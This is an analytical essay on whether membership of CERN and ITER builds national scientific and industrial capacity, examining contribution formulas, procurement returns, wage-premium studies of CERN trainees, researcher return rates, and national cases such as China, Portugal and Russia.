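# How participation in CERN and ITER built national scientific and industrial capacity

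## How CERN and ITER are paid for, staffed and supplied

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs the world's largest physics laboratory, on the border between France and Switzerland near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Many governments share the cost of each, and besides physics they expect trained people, orders for national firms and know-how they can use at home. How far membership delivers these benefits now matters outside physics too, because advocates of a joint AI project, an international organisation in which several states would build advanced AI together, often call it a "CERN for AI".

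### Members, votes and subscriptions

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954. CERN now has 25 member states and 11 associate members, according to its *Our Member States*. Member states pay into the budget and vote in the governing council, and their companies and citizens can compete for contracts and jobs. Associate members, including India, Brazil, Pakistan and Türkiye, pay much less and have narrower rights. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and bars it from military work. Training researchers has been one of the laboratory's stated purposes from the start.

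CERN's members pay in cash, in proportion to national income. Every three years the council sets each state's share from its average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics, and it may adjust the figure for a poorer member. For 2026 CERN puts the total at 1,232 million Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4 percent of that, the United Kingdom 15.1 percent, France 13.0 percent and Estonia 0.17 percent, but each has one vote in the council. India, an associate member, pays 18.9 million francs.

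Countries that join CERN late also pay for what the others have already built. According to Brouwer (2026), *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*, a budget presentation to CERN's governing bodies, Slovenia became a full member in June 2025 and made a special contribution of 4.1 million francs, partly in kind. This was 1.25 times its full annual contribution.

ITER is younger than CERN and organised differently. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the ITER Agreement on 21 November 2006, and it entered into force on 24 October 2007 for an initial 35 years. The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines hot fusion fuel with magnets, and is meant to show that fusion can work as an energy source. The members plan twenty years of experiments once it is operating.

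Europe, as host, bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members bear 9.1 percent each, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Members*. India owes the same share as the United States, despite the difference in their incomes. Members make nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. Voting power depends more on contributions than it does at CERN. Under the Agreement that accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), the council weights each member's vote by its contribution, but it decides the largest matters, such as the total budget and the choice of Director-General, unanimously.

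Leaving is also harder. Any member except the host may give notice once the Agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. The reason is that a tokamak missing one member's parts is useless to the rest. *ITER Project* (2024), published by US ITER, the project's American arm, describes the members as "strongly mutually dependent".

### Where a unit of public money goes

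Poland's contribution to CERN for 2026 is 40.8 million Swiss francs. It is pooled with other countries' contributions in a common budget, part of which pays salaries. *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancies Technopolis and CSIL, reports that CERN employed about 2,700 staff and another 1,000 graduates and fellows in 2024. It also counts students, apprentices and interns in the hundreds each year. Polish graduates can compete for these places, usually for a few years.

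CERN also spends part of its budget on purchases, which it makes centrally. In 2025 it placed 29,300 orders as part of a total expenditure of 633 million francs, which includes spending for the experiments and from other outside funds. Polish firms must compete with firms from the other member states for these orders. Most orders are very small, but from 1999 to 2024 those above 400,000 francs made up about half of the total value of 14 billion. A firm's chance of substantial work therefore depends on a small number of tenders, and CERN issued 106 invitations to tender in 2025. Poland has no guarantee that its contribution will return as contracts, but CERN does track how each member's contracts compare with its contribution. *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member as "poorly balanced" when its share of supply contracts falls below its share of the budget. This test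 reflects juste retour, the principle that each member's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays.

Researchers at a Polish physics institute use CERN's accelerators and help to build the detectors, but CERN meets only part of the cost of the experiments. National funding agencies pay the rest, on top of the subscription. A country therefore spends more on taking part than the figure in CERN's table, and some of the capacity that observers credit to membership comes from this national funding.

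About 13,000 people from 950 institutions in more than 80 countries use CERN's facilities each year, and many of those countries are not members. The subscription brings further rights, as Chile's case shows. Chilean universities had worked on CERN experiments for years under a 1991 cooperation agreement. When Chile became an associate member on 2 April 2026, its nationals gained the right to apply for limited-duration staff posts and graduate programmes, and its firms gained the right to bid for contracts (CERN, 2026). Chilean doctoral students on detector teams already had much of the scientific benefit before then, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to membership. The same applies to any country whose scientists were at CERN before its government joined.

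Korea's money for ITER goes first to its domestic agency, which orders Korea's components from Korean industry and delivers them to the site. Each member has such an agency, with its own staff and budget. The agency and the ITER Organization in France sign a procurement arrangement, which sets out what Korea will make, to what specification and for what credit. A Korean firm or research institute then wins a contract from its own government's agency. One advantage of this method, according to *What is the European contribution to ITER?* by Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, is that contributing components does not depend on exchange rates.

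The ITER Organization assigns each arrangement a value in ITER Units of Account, a currency used only for bookkeeping, so that every member can see that it is carrying its agreed share. The member is credited with this value, which can be higher or lower than the cost of making the part at home. A member whose industry has never made such a part, and goes through several failed prototypes before it succeeds, earns the same credit as an experienced one and covers the extra cost of learning from its own budget.

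Members also send cash to the ITER Organization in France, which received 541 million euros in cash and 82 million euros in kind in 2023. The nine-tenths figure seems to describe how the members divided the construction work as a whole, so it is a poor guide to any single year's accounts. Cash pays, among other things, for the central staff, who numbered 1,066 in 2023 and are either employed directly or seconded by the members. The Director-General appoints staff on their qualifications but must also keep an adequate distribution of posts in relation to contributions. Each appointment runs for up to five years at a time. According to the ITER Organization's *2021 ITER Financial Report*, about 300 associates, visiting researchers, experts and interns worked alongside the staff in 2021. CERN's yearly intake of students was larger than that. ITER has so far been more a construction site than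 a laboratory, and fewer young researchers pass through it.

A member of CERN pays for the chance to compete for contracts, and if its firms cannot meet the specification, they lose the tender and another country's firm builds the part. ITER members must produce certain parts whether or not their industry is ready. This arrangement is worse for a government that wants the machine built cheaply and soon, but it may well be better for one that wants its industry to learn, provided its firms can learn to make the parts at all.

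At both CERN and ITER, access to contracts depends on membership, which a country can lose. When the United Kingdom withdrew from Euratom, the European atomic energy body through which it had taken part in ITER, the project honoured its existing contracts with British companies and institutes but stopped signing new ones. Switzerland, which had also dropped out, rejoined on 1 January 2026, and its firms may compete for contracts again.

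### Four channels

These arrangements could build lasting capacity in participating countries through four channels. The most familiar is training. Students and recent graduates, known in the literature as early-career researchers, spend a few years at the project and gain skills they would otherwise have learned more slowly or not at all. CERN trains people this way on a large scale.

Training adds to a country's stock of skill only if the person ends up working there, so return has to count as a separate channel. Portugal gains little from an engineer who leaves Geneva for a bank in London, however much the engineer has gained. The benefit to the country depends on how many people go home, whether they find a laboratory or company that can use their skills, and what they start. Seconded staff at ITER have an advantage here because they come from an employer at home.

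Contracts build capacity in firms rather than in individuals. A supplier that has to satisfy an unusually demanding customer may learn methods it can reuse in other products, which is known as technological learning. It may also win new customers who see the order as a mark of quality. CERN offers the best evidence on these effects because it has kept records of the more than 1.3 million orders it has placed since 1999.

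The remaining channel, own manufacture with shared know-how, is found mainly at ITER. A member's industry makes a major part itself, and all members have access to the results and intellectual property the project generates. In principle, India can learn from the magnets China makes as well as from its own parts. But a member with access to a design may still be unable to build from it, and much of the argument about ITER is about this gap.

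### What counts as a gain

National capacity means a country's own trained people, firms, facilities and designs that let it do the work without the joint project. This excludes much of what governments like to count, such as income from selling electricity to CERN. In *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement*, a study for the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, Streicher and Gabelberger (2025) calculated that electricity made up 8.7 percent of the value of CERN's orders between 1999 and 2024. Nearly all of that money goes to France, but a utility learns nothing about accelerators by supplying one with power. The same holds for heating, site security and temporary staff. A country can therefore earn a lot from CERN's budget and gain almost no capacity, or in theory gain capacity while earning little.

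How much a country gains from membership also depends on its absorptive capacity, the economists' term for the prior skill, equipment and research that a country or firm needs to make use of the knowledge it receives. Suppose two countries receive the complete drawings of a superconducting magnet, but only one has a plant that can make the wire and engineers who have wound smaller coils. The drawings are very useful to that country and may go unused in the other. Absorptive capacity raises the gain from membership but also makes it harder to prove, because the countries best able to use what they receive are also the most likely to have succeeded without it.

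Measuring the effect of membership requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Suppose a company that makes vacuum chambers has a turnover of 10 million euros in the year before its first CERN order and 13 million five years later. A similar company in the same country, with the same number of employees but no CERN order, grows from 10 million to 11.5 million over the same years because demand for vacuum equipment is rising everywhere. On that comparison, the order accounts for at most half of the first company's 30 percent growth.

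The contract may explain less of the supplier's growth than it seems to, because CERN did not choose the supplier at random. The company won the tender because it could already meet a difficult specification at a good price, and perhaps also because its ambitious owner had just hired better engineers. It would probably have outgrown a neighbouring company without the contract. Researchers call this selection, and it makes a simple before-and-after comparison overstate the project's effect.

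Rosemberg and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by matching 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with non-suppliers of the same country, industry, type and size in the year before the order. They attributed to CERN only the difference between the two groups. Within five years, the suppliers' turnover was on average 14 percent higher. In a separate survey, 73 percent of responding suppliers said their sales had increased. The survey had no comparison group, and about a third of the suppliers that received it replied. Satisfied suppliers may have been more likely to reply. Matching does not remove the problem either, because balance sheets record size and industry but not how good a firm's engineers were. A comparison with companies that bid for the same contract and narrowly lost would come closer to isolating CERN's effect.

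Selection is even stricter for people. Almost 19,000 people applied for positions at CERN in 2024 and 167 got one, fewer than one in a hundred. Those hired would probably have had good careers elsewhere, so comparing them with the average physics graduate overstates CERN's effect on their careers. Students compete separately for places, but the same problem arises wherever applicants outnumber places.

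Selection also affects whole countries, and statistics help least here. ITER's members already had their own fusion research programmes when they signed the Agreement, which refers to those programmes repeatedly. A member's own programme is both a reason to join and another possible explanation for what the member can do afterwards. ITER has only seven members, and there are few similar non-members to compare them with. Crediting ITER with a country's progress therefore requires dated evidence about particular components, showing what the country's firms could make before they took on an ITER component, what they had to learn to deliver it, and whether the same people and plant then contributed to a machine at home.

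## What training at CERN does for careers and earnings

Training is the channel that reaches the most people. Nearly 37,000 early-career researchers have taken part in experiments at CERN since 1993, including those at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its 27-kilometre proton collider, according to *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (Delugas, Giffoni and colleagues, 2025). For about ten years, economists have tried to measure what these people gained, usually as a wage premium, the extra pay a person earns because of time spent at CERN. Most estimates lie between 4 and 12 percent, but none is based on a comparison between people who trained at CERN and similar people who did not, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

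### What a young researcher does there

Most early-career researchers at CERN have no contract with the laboratory. A university or institute sends them as members of a team that works on one of the large detectors. About half of them stay for longer periods, up to three years. The others come for weeks or months at a time and do the rest of the work at their home institution. CERN also runs its own doctoral programme, which had about 180 students a year in the 2010s. These students work under a CERN supervisor and receive an allowance for up to two years, or three in exceptional cases, but their home university awards the degree.

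Students at CERN learn mostly by doing work that the experiment depends on. *A "LHC Premium" for Early Career Researchers?* (Camporesi, Catalano and colleagues, 2016) reports that the current and former LHC students it surveyed had spent about half of their time on data analysis and 11 percent on writing papers or theses. The analysis involves a lot of programming, which is useful well outside physics. Other students design and build parts of the detectors, or work on accelerator technology such as superconducting magnets, radiofrequency systems and radiation-tolerant electronics.

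Students and their supervisors disagree about the value of the contacts they make. Catalano, Giffoni and Morretta, in *Human and social capital accumulation within Research Infrastructures*, asked people who had trained at CERN which skills they had improved there. Technical skills came first, at 86 percent, while 56 percent named building and using networks of collaborators. The senior scientists who lead the teams put networking first, at 85 percent, with technical skills at 70 percent. Team leaders have watched many careers and may see benefits that their students do not yet see. The evidence from job searches supports the students, though. In *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience*, Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2019) asked people who had left particle physics whether the CERN network had helped them find work. Of these, 69 percent said no and 19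 percent said that colleagues had helped.

The skills people take from CERN are fairly general. Rosemberg and colleagues surveyed CERN's alumni network in July 2025 and received 982 answers to 10,394 invitations. In later jobs, 80 percent of respondents had made much use of what they learned about working in multicultural teams, and 32 percent had made much use of concepts from particle physics. Alumni benefit from having skills that suit many employers, but these skills are less useful to a government that joined CERN to build expertise in accelerators.

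### What they expect to earn

The estimate of 5 to 12 percent comes from Camporesi and colleagues, who used 318 answers collected between October 2014 and March 2015, mostly in interviews at CERN. Of the respondents, 141 were still students and 177 had jobs, some at CERN itself. Each gave the salary they expected at the end of their career, and the researchers grouped the answers into five bands, from under 30,000 euros to over 60,000. They then estimated how the expected band varied with length of stay, allowing for sex, age, degree, sector and other factors. Each extra month at CERN raised the probability of expecting 50,000 to 60,000 euros by 0.125 percentage points, and of expecting more than 60,000 by 0.268 points. Over the average stay of about 44 months, that comes to 5.5 and 11.8 percentage points.

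These numbers are changes in the chance that someone picks a particular band, although Camporesi and colleagues present them as a percentage of salary. If the chance of picking the top band rises from 70 to 82 percent, expected salary might be slightly or much higher, and the model cannot distinguish the two. The top band also had no upper limit, and 79 percent of employed respondents expected to end up in it.

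In 2018 Catalano and colleagues sent a similar questionnaire through the alumni network and received 438 valid answers, a 15 percent response rate. The same calculation gave them 5 to 11 percent, so the same objection applies. Their direct question about pay is more informative. Of the respondents, 34 percent saw no difference between their own pay, current or expected, and that of peers without CERN experience. Another 29 percent put their advantage at up to 10 percent, 25 percent put it at 11 to 30 percent, and 12 percent put it higher.

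Catalano and colleagues checked their premium of 5 to 12 percent in two other ways. First, they asked 322 team leaders, of whom 54 percent considered that range reasonable and 31 percent would have expected more. But the question stated the range before asking for their view, and Delugas and colleagues object that people tend to anchor on a number they have just read. The second check used salary statistics, mostly American. Physicists with a doctorate started on about 71,000 dollars and those with a master's degree on about 53,000, a gap of 34 percent, or 8.4 percent for each of four years of study. Catalano and colleagues treated a period at CERN as equivalent to one such year, so the resulting premium of 8.4 percent fell within their range. The result depends entirely on that choice, which is odd because the average stay in their sample was almost four years.

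The 2025 alumni survey produced lower figures. On average, 437 people estimated that they earned 4 percent more than peers with a similar education but no CERN experience, and expected a 5 percent advantage in the long run. Rosemberg and colleagues convert the current premium into 3,700 to 7,800 euros a year. They also break it down by age, sex and location, reporting 13 percent for alumni outside the EU and 2 percent for those inside it. The breakdown covers fewer than 50 people, only eight of them outside the EU, which is too small a sample to be reliable.

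Expected and self-reported premiums are weak evidence because respondents have to estimate both salaries being compared. A 28-year-old doctoral student has to predict her own salary decades ahead and that of someone CERN turned down. Graduates often overestimate their future earnings. Satisfied alumni, like satisfied suppliers, are probably also more likely to reply, and they may credit the laboratory with their success. Alumni can report their current pay much more accurately, since they need only a payslip, but this does not show what they would have earned without CERN.

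### What they actually earn

Delugas and colleagues asked for actual salaries. They surveyed former CERN researchers between April 2020 and September 2022 and received 710 answers. They then removed incomplete answers and people who were still at CERN, had stayed for more than eight years or were over 40. This left 196 people, with an average stay of 41 months and an average gross salary of 77,401 euros. For these people they estimated a version of the equation that labour economists have used since the 1970s to explain pay:

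ln(salary) = a + b × ln(months at CERN) + c × [ln(months at CERN)]² + terms for education, work experience, other training, job, sector and country

The logarithms (ln) turn the coefficients into percentage effects, and the squared term allows each extra month to add less than the one before. Everyone in the sample had been at CERN, so b and c are estimated by comparing people who stayed longer with those who stayed for less time. Delugas and colleagues conclude that an average stay raises pay by 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 10 percent. At the average salary, 7 percent is about 5,400 euros a year.

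This is the best estimate available, but I would trust its direction more than its size. A research group is more likely to extend the stay of someone it values, and that person would probably earn more anywhere. The 7 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the published coefficients (0.39 for b and −0.04 for c), which imply that someone who stayed 41 months earns about a fifth more than someone who stayed 12.

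Research on other kinds of training suggests how much selection could matter. Delugas and colleagues review this literature and put the typical return to formal training at 3 to 6 percent. Estimates can be much lower once researchers account for who gets the training. Schøne found a return of about 1 percent in Norway, and Leuven and Oosterbeek found no significant effect in Dutch firms. Delugas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate a true premium without a control group, and they suggest finding such a group at the universities that send people to CERN. Applicants whom CERN shortlisted and then rejected would be another good comparison.

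Even a real wage premium would not prove that people learned anything at CERN. Employers may pay more for CERN on a CV because they take it as a sign that the candidate was already able and determined, which economists call signalling. The difference matters to member states because skills add to national capacity, while a signal only helps employers find people who were already skilled. Delugas and colleagues argue that skills explain most of the premium, since people who stayed longer reported improving more skills. They had planned a stronger test, comparing employees with the self-employed, who don't need to signal their ability to an employer, but only three of the 196 were self-employed. When they added skills to the wage equation, the skills did not predict higher pay, and the number of technical and scientific skills had a negative effect in some versions. They attribute this to the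 close link between skills and length of stay. That may be right, but the case for skills then rests largely on what people reported about themselves.

The four studies are also not independent of one another. Giffoni co-wrote three of them, Catalano worked on three, and the consultancy CSIL contributed to all four. CERN staff co-wrote two, and CERN helped fund the research behind a third. This doesn't make the results wrong, but asking overlapping groups of willing alumni similar questions would tend to produce similar answers.

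### Where they work now

In 2016 CERN's Director-General, Fabiola Gianotti, appointed a study group to find out what had become of students who wrote their theses on the LHC experiments. Its first questionnaire went to about 470 people, and 282 answered. The group then opened the survey to anyone who had worked with CERN. Its members, Bianchin and colleagues, report 2,692 answers, 757 of them from people who had left particle physics. Of those who left, 32 percent did so as doctoral students and 43 percent after a postdoctoral post, so the results cover a wider group than thesis students.

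At the time of the survey, 58 percent of the leavers worked in the private sector and another 5 percent had their own business. CERN Courier's *Assessing CERN's impact on careers* (2019) combines these groups as 63 percent. A further 28 percent worked in the public sector, about half of them in academia. Among those in private companies, 36 percent were in information technology, 12 percent in finance, 12 percent in high-tech companies and 11 percent in consulting. The most common job title was software engineer, followed by analyst and manager.

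Many of them had not planned to leave. The most common reason, given by 43 percent, was that the path to a permanent post was too insecure, and 24 percent had looked for one without success. Bianchin and colleagues add these figures to attribute almost 70 percent of departures to career insecurity, but respondents could give several reasons, so the sum may count some people twice. Even so, the skills people gain at CERN reach industry partly because particle physics trains more people than it can employ, which CERN did not plan as a way of supplying industry.

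Only 20 to 30 percent of the people the group approached replied, and most of the respondents who had left CERN had done so in the previous six or seven years. Bianchin and colleagues warn that the results do not represent everyone who has worked at CERN, but newer figures are broadly consistent with them. In October 2025, 23 percent of the alumni network's members, who include some people still at CERN, worked in computing, 20 percent in research and 6 percent in education. Another 5 percent worked in electrical and electronic manufacturing, and 4 percent each in banking, aerospace and mechanical engineering. In Delugas and colleagues' sample, half worked in industry and finance and 41 percent in academia and research.

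### Seven percent over a career

An engineer who leaves CERN at 30 and earns the average salary of 77,401 euros would gain 5,400 euros a year by Delugas and colleagues' estimate, with a range of 1,500 to 7,700. The gain would be closer to 5,100 euros because that salary already includes the premium. The career totals are calculated with the same gain in euros every year, before tax and without inflation. The table also shows the totals discounted by 3 percent a year, because money received later is worth less than money now.

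| How long the premium lasts | 1,500 euros a year | 5,400 euros a year | 7,700 euros a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, no discount | 15,000 | 54,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 years, 3 percent discount | 12,800 | 46,100 | 65,700 |
| 40 years, no discount | 60,000 | 216,000 | 308,000 |
| 40 years, 3 percent discount | 34,700 | 124,800 | 178,000 |

The evidence supports the ten-year figures better than the forty-year ones, because almost everyone in the sample had worked for less than ten years since leaving CERN. Delugas and colleagues also ran their equation on 111 former CERN researchers over 40 and found no statistically significant effect of time at CERN on pay. They take this as a sign that experience gradually replaces early training as the main influence on pay. But the coefficient for the older group (0.25) was not far below that for the younger one (0.39), and both were imprecise, so it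 is unclear how long the premium lasts. A government that used 216,000 euros per person to justify its subscription would be relying mostly on an assumption about how long it lasts.

### Pay and national capacity

These sums go to the engineer, wherever she lives. Of the 196 people in the sample, 45 worked in Switzerland, 22 in Germany, seven in Poland and three in Portugal. The wage equation adjusts for country of work because Swiss salaries would otherwise distort the comparison. This is the right way to measure an effect on pay, but it counts a Polish physicist in Zurich the same as one in Warsaw, although only the second adds to Poland's capacity.

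Pay can be a misleading guide to what a country gains. Catalano and colleagues found that people in research expected lower salaries than people in industry or finance. A physicist who goes home to start a detector group at a public university may therefore earn less than a colleague who joins a bank, and so lower the average wage premium. But she may also add far more to her country's ability to build detectors. None of the wage studies measures how many people return or what they do at home.

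## Researchers who went home and what they built

Nobody seems to have counted, country by country, how many people go home after training at CERN. The nearest substitute, a 2017 survey, suggests that many Greek, Indian and Italian physicists stayed abroad. The best-documented returns are to China, which has never been a member of CERN. Former CERN researchers led the construction there of a collider detector, neutrino experiments and a neutron source. They could do so because the Chinese government paid for these projects.

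### How skills travel home

Someone sent to CERN by a university or funding agency learns things that papers leave out. The published design of a particle detector gives its dimensions and materials, but someone who has built one also knows which faults appear in the first beam tests and how to trace them. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and it moves mainly with the people who have it. A few of those who go home and find a post that uses the skill will found a research group, train students or lead the construction of a machine, which gives the country an ability it did not have before.

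Most of the losses come after training. Some people take jobs abroad, often at CERN itself. Others go home and find no detector group, accelerator or company that needs their skills. The lack of work at home also keeps people abroad, because an engineer who has specialised in superconducting magnets has little reason to return to a country where nobody uses them.

### How many return

For each country, the published tables of the 2017 survey by Bianchin and colleagues show how many respondents were nationals and how many, of any nationality, lived there. The second number is an upper limit on how many nationals had gone home. For example, 14 Greek respondents had left particle physics, but only three respondents of any nationality who had left the field lived in Greece, so at most three of the 14 were living at home.

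| Country | Still in particle physics: nationals | Still in particle physics: residents | Left particle physics: nationals | Left particle physics: residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 43 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| China | 39 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| India | 83 | 54 | 16 | 5 |
| Italy | 373 | 210 | 105 | 52 |
| Portugal | 28 | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| Poland | 38 | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| Spain | 95 | 61 | 17 | 11 |
| Russia | 69 | 52 | 10 | 9 |
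| Brazil | 43 | 34 | 21 | 20 |
| Germany | 204 | 203 | 112 | 110 |

The figures for people who had left the field are a better guide to who went home, because many of those still in it lived near Geneva for work. Of those still in the field, 428 lived in Switzerland but only 37 were Swiss nationals. Among those who had left, no more than half of the Italians and Portuguese and no more than a third of the Indians lived in their home countries. Bianchin and colleagues write that many people return home when they look for a job outside research. That may be true of Germans and Brazilians, but it cannot be true of most of the Greeks or Indians who answered.

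Most of these numbers are small, and the survey misses anyone who went home after it was done. It may also be biased, because Bianchin and colleagues reached many former CERN researchers through the institutes that had employed them, and an institute in Athens may have lost touch with the people who moved furthest away.

FCT (2024), Portugal's national research funding agency, traced people whose doctorates it had funded in all subjects and found that about 60 percent were doing research in Portugal. The share was lower for more recent graduates. The figure is not directly comparable with the CERN survey, which recorded where people lived, but it suggests that Portugal has trouble keeping its researchers whether or not they train in Geneva.

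### National trainee schemes

Some CERN members run their own schemes to send graduates there and bring them back. Portugal started one in 1996, with one-year contracts that could be renewed once. CERN and FCT, Portugal's science funding agency, shared the cost of the trainees' living allowance. Trainees worked in fields such as cryogenics, ultra-high vacuum and superconducting magnets. CERN had taken 220 of them by September 2019 (Taillieu, 2019, *Yearly follow-up meeting of the Administrative Agreement between FCT and CERN*).

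FCT was unclear about what would count as success. FCT's *Highlights of the Portuguese Traineeship Programme at CERN, ESA and ESO* (2022), a brochure first issued in 2015, states that the agency expects trainees to return after two years and strengthen Portuguese industry. But the agency's president also counts careers abroad and jobs at the host organisations as success, and the chair of the evaluation panel is pleased that many trainees join their permanent staff. FCT sent a questionnaire to the 71 trainees of 2010 to 2014, but only 38 replied, so the survey could not have established how many of the group went home.

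The programme of CERN's *2022 Follow-up Meeting* (2022) lists one former trainee, Diogo Castro, who became a CERN fellow and then joined the staff. Another, Andreia Maia Oliveira, developed detectors at CERN for checking radiotherapy beams. This led to a doctorate at the University of Bern and a CERN fellowship, and by October 2023 she was working at MedAustron, a cancer treatment centre in Austria. Her account appears in *Portugal no CERN* (2023), a dossier by LIP, Portugal's particle-physics laboratory. Portugal had not yet built the proton-therapy centres that would need much of her expertise, but the dossier describes a programme of 30 doctoral grants to train people for them.

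Portugal ended the scheme in 2019. *CERN and Portuguese Industry* (Antão, 2023), a presentation by the official who links Portuguese firms with CERN, reports that FCT seemed to have no plans to revive it. In December 2022 Antão emailed the coordinators of more than 100 master's courses about internships at CERN and ITER, and in 2023 the number of Portuguese candidates for CERN's own technical student programme rose tenfold. He doesn't claim that the emails caused all of the increase, but it suggests that many students had not known about the opportunity. A country can therefore also lose the benefit because students don't know they can apply, which is much cheaper to fix than a lack of jobs at home.

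Spain began a similar scheme, FTEC, in 2015. COIT's *Programa FTEC, convocatoria 2015* gives its aims as strengthening the Spanish presence at CERN in certain technologies and training a group of specialists in accelerators and detectors. CERN (2018) reports 799 applications for 53 places over the first three years. Spain later set up a network to connect trainees with Spanish companies that work with CERN, which addresses the problem of finding a job at home. There seems to be no published count of where the trainees went or what became of the rejected applicants.

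Portugal and Spain have more people at CERN than their payments would suggest. Portugal paid about 1.1 percent of the budget in 2023 and had 2.2 percent of the staff and 4.8 percent of the fellows, according to LIP. Spain paid 6.9 percent in 2018 and had 12.1 percent of the fellows, according to Capeans (2019). These figures count people who have not come home, though governments like to quote them as a return on the subscription. People who stay can still be useful to their home country. Gomes, a Portuguese engineer who helped to build LIP's first electronics card for CERN in 1986, moved to Geneva after his thesis and later became CERN's contact person for the trainee scheme. I would count this as access to CERN rather than national capacity.

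### Small programmes and associate membership

Countries with small programmes can join CERN more cheaply as associate members, as Chile did. Associate membership gives their people access to jobs and training, which helps them to leave, and their countries have to give them reasons to return.

Ukraine shows how large the losses can be. Among respondents to the 2017 survey who were still in particle physics, 19 were Ukrainian and only one lived in Ukraine. Ukraine had been an associate member of CERN for about a year, so membership can't have caused the pattern, but it isn't clear that membership would have reversed it. Full membership does not solve the problem for a small country. Slovakia, a full member, had 14 nationals but only four residents in the two groups combined.

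Domestic funding probably matters more than the type of membership. LIP compares Portugal with Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, which has a similar economy and about 7 million people to Portugal's 10 million. In 2022 Flanders spent 2.5 million euros directly on the LHC experiments, while Portugal spent 1.2 million. Antão points out that Portugal also has no large research facility of its own. LIP has an interest in this argument because it would receive much of any extra money, but its comparison fits the survey figures for people who had left the field.

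### Physicists who built something at home

Wang Yifang was a student in Nanjing when Samuel Ting, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was recruiting for L3, one of four experiments on the collider that CERN ran before the LHC. Ting chose five to ten students a year and placed them with institutes in the collaboration. In *Interview of Yifang Wang* (Zierler, 2020), Wang recalled that he and his fellow students thought particle physics was too difficult and costly for China, and that they would probably not find jobs there afterwards.

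Wang arrived at the University of Florence in October 1985 and spent about half of the next six years at CERN. He worked on the simulation, construction, electronics and beam tests of part of the L3 experiment's hadron calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles such as protons. For his thesis he searched L3's data for hypothetical particles called excited leptons and found none.

Before returning to China, Wang Yifang spent four years at MIT and five at Stanford, where he led work on the electronics, data collection and analysis for Palo Verde, an American experiment on neutrinos from a nuclear reactor, according to his World Economic Forum biography. In 2001 he joined the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing and led the design and construction of BESIII, a detector for the city's collider. In 2003 he proposed the Daya Bay experiment. In 2012 it produced the first conclusive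 measurement of θ13, one of the quantities that govern how neutrinos change from one type to another, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017). He became the institute's director in 2011 and later led the construction of JUNO, another neutrino experiment.

CERN deserves only part of the credit for what Wang built in China. He learned to build a large detector while working on L3, which was good preparation for BESIII. But the closest model for Daya Bay was Palo Verde, since both experiments detected neutrinos from reactors. He also spent almost ten years in the United States before returning, and would have had little to return to without a collider in Beijing and a government willing to pay for a new detector. His career also doesn't fit well with the idea that CERN's benefits go to the countries that pay for it. Italy, a member state, trained him and even paid for his Italian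 lessons, but he went on to direct a laboratory in China.

Chen Hesheng had a similar career. He took his doctorate at MIT, began working at CERN in 1982 and joined the L3 experiment. He later directed the Beijing institute. China Daily's *Chen Hesheng* (2025) credits him with leading the major upgrade of Beijing's collider and the China Spallation Neutron Source, which produces neutron beams for studying materials. Wang and Chen are well known because they succeeded, so their careers are poor evidence of what usually happens. Tracing all the students in Ting's programme, including those who never went back, would be a much better test.

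Portugal is an example on a smaller scale. It founded LIP in 1986, the year it joined CERN, so its physicists had a home institute from the start. A group at the University of Coimbra has since worked with LIP to adapt resistive plate chambers, a type of gas detector used in particle physics, for medical scanners. The group built its first prototype, for scanning the brains of mice, with its own funds and material left over from LIP's CERN projects. According to the group's own figures, which its member Antero Abrunhosa gives in LIP's dossier, the prototype could resolve details of 0.3 millimetres, compared with 0.8 for the best commercial machine. A scanner for human brains was in its final tests in October 2023. Clinical trials had not yet started, but Portugal now has a team that can design such a machine.

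### Staff at ITER

ITER's project associates remain employed by their home institutes while they work in France, so they have a post to return to. After India's prime minister visited in February 2025, ITER reported that about 200 Indian staff and project associates were on site and that many more had trained there on assignments of three to five years. Those from the Institute for Plasma Research in Gujarat can go back to a laboratory that has run its own tokamak, Aditya, since 1989.

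The figure of 200 is the number of people India sends, but a country gains expertise from a secondment only when the person returns. There seems to be no published count of how many Indian, Chinese or Korean staff returned to fusion work at home. ITER also recruits people who already have fusion experience, so a country with a strong programme may contribute more expertise to the project than it gains, at least at first.

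The most specific Chinese claim about people trained through ITER comes from Duan Xuru, chief fusion expert at the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. He told Global Times, in *International cooperation boosts China's competitiveness in controlled nuclear fusion* (2024), that ITER had helped Chinese companies, institutes and universities train people in tokamak construction, component manufacturing and large-project management. He gave no numbers, and he had reason to praise the project because his employer had just won a contract to assemble part of the reactor. Most of the people he describes probably learned by making ITER parts in Chinese factories and laboratories without leaving the country, so China did not have to persuade them to return.

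### What Russia kept

Russian institutes took part in CERN under a cooperation agreement, as Russia was never a member state. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council decided not to renew the agreement, and it lapsed on 30 November 2024. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. Russia remains a member of ITER, where the other partners need its components.

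Russia probably kept most of its trained people. In the 2017 survey, 69 Russian respondents were still in particle physics, and 52 respondents of any nationality who were still in the field lived in Russia. Few of the 52 are likely to have been foreigners, so perhaps three-quarters of the 69 Russians lived in Russia. Russia also kept its ability to build accelerators, which it had long before it worked with CERN. The Soviet proton accelerator at Protvino was the most powerful in the world when it opened in 1967.

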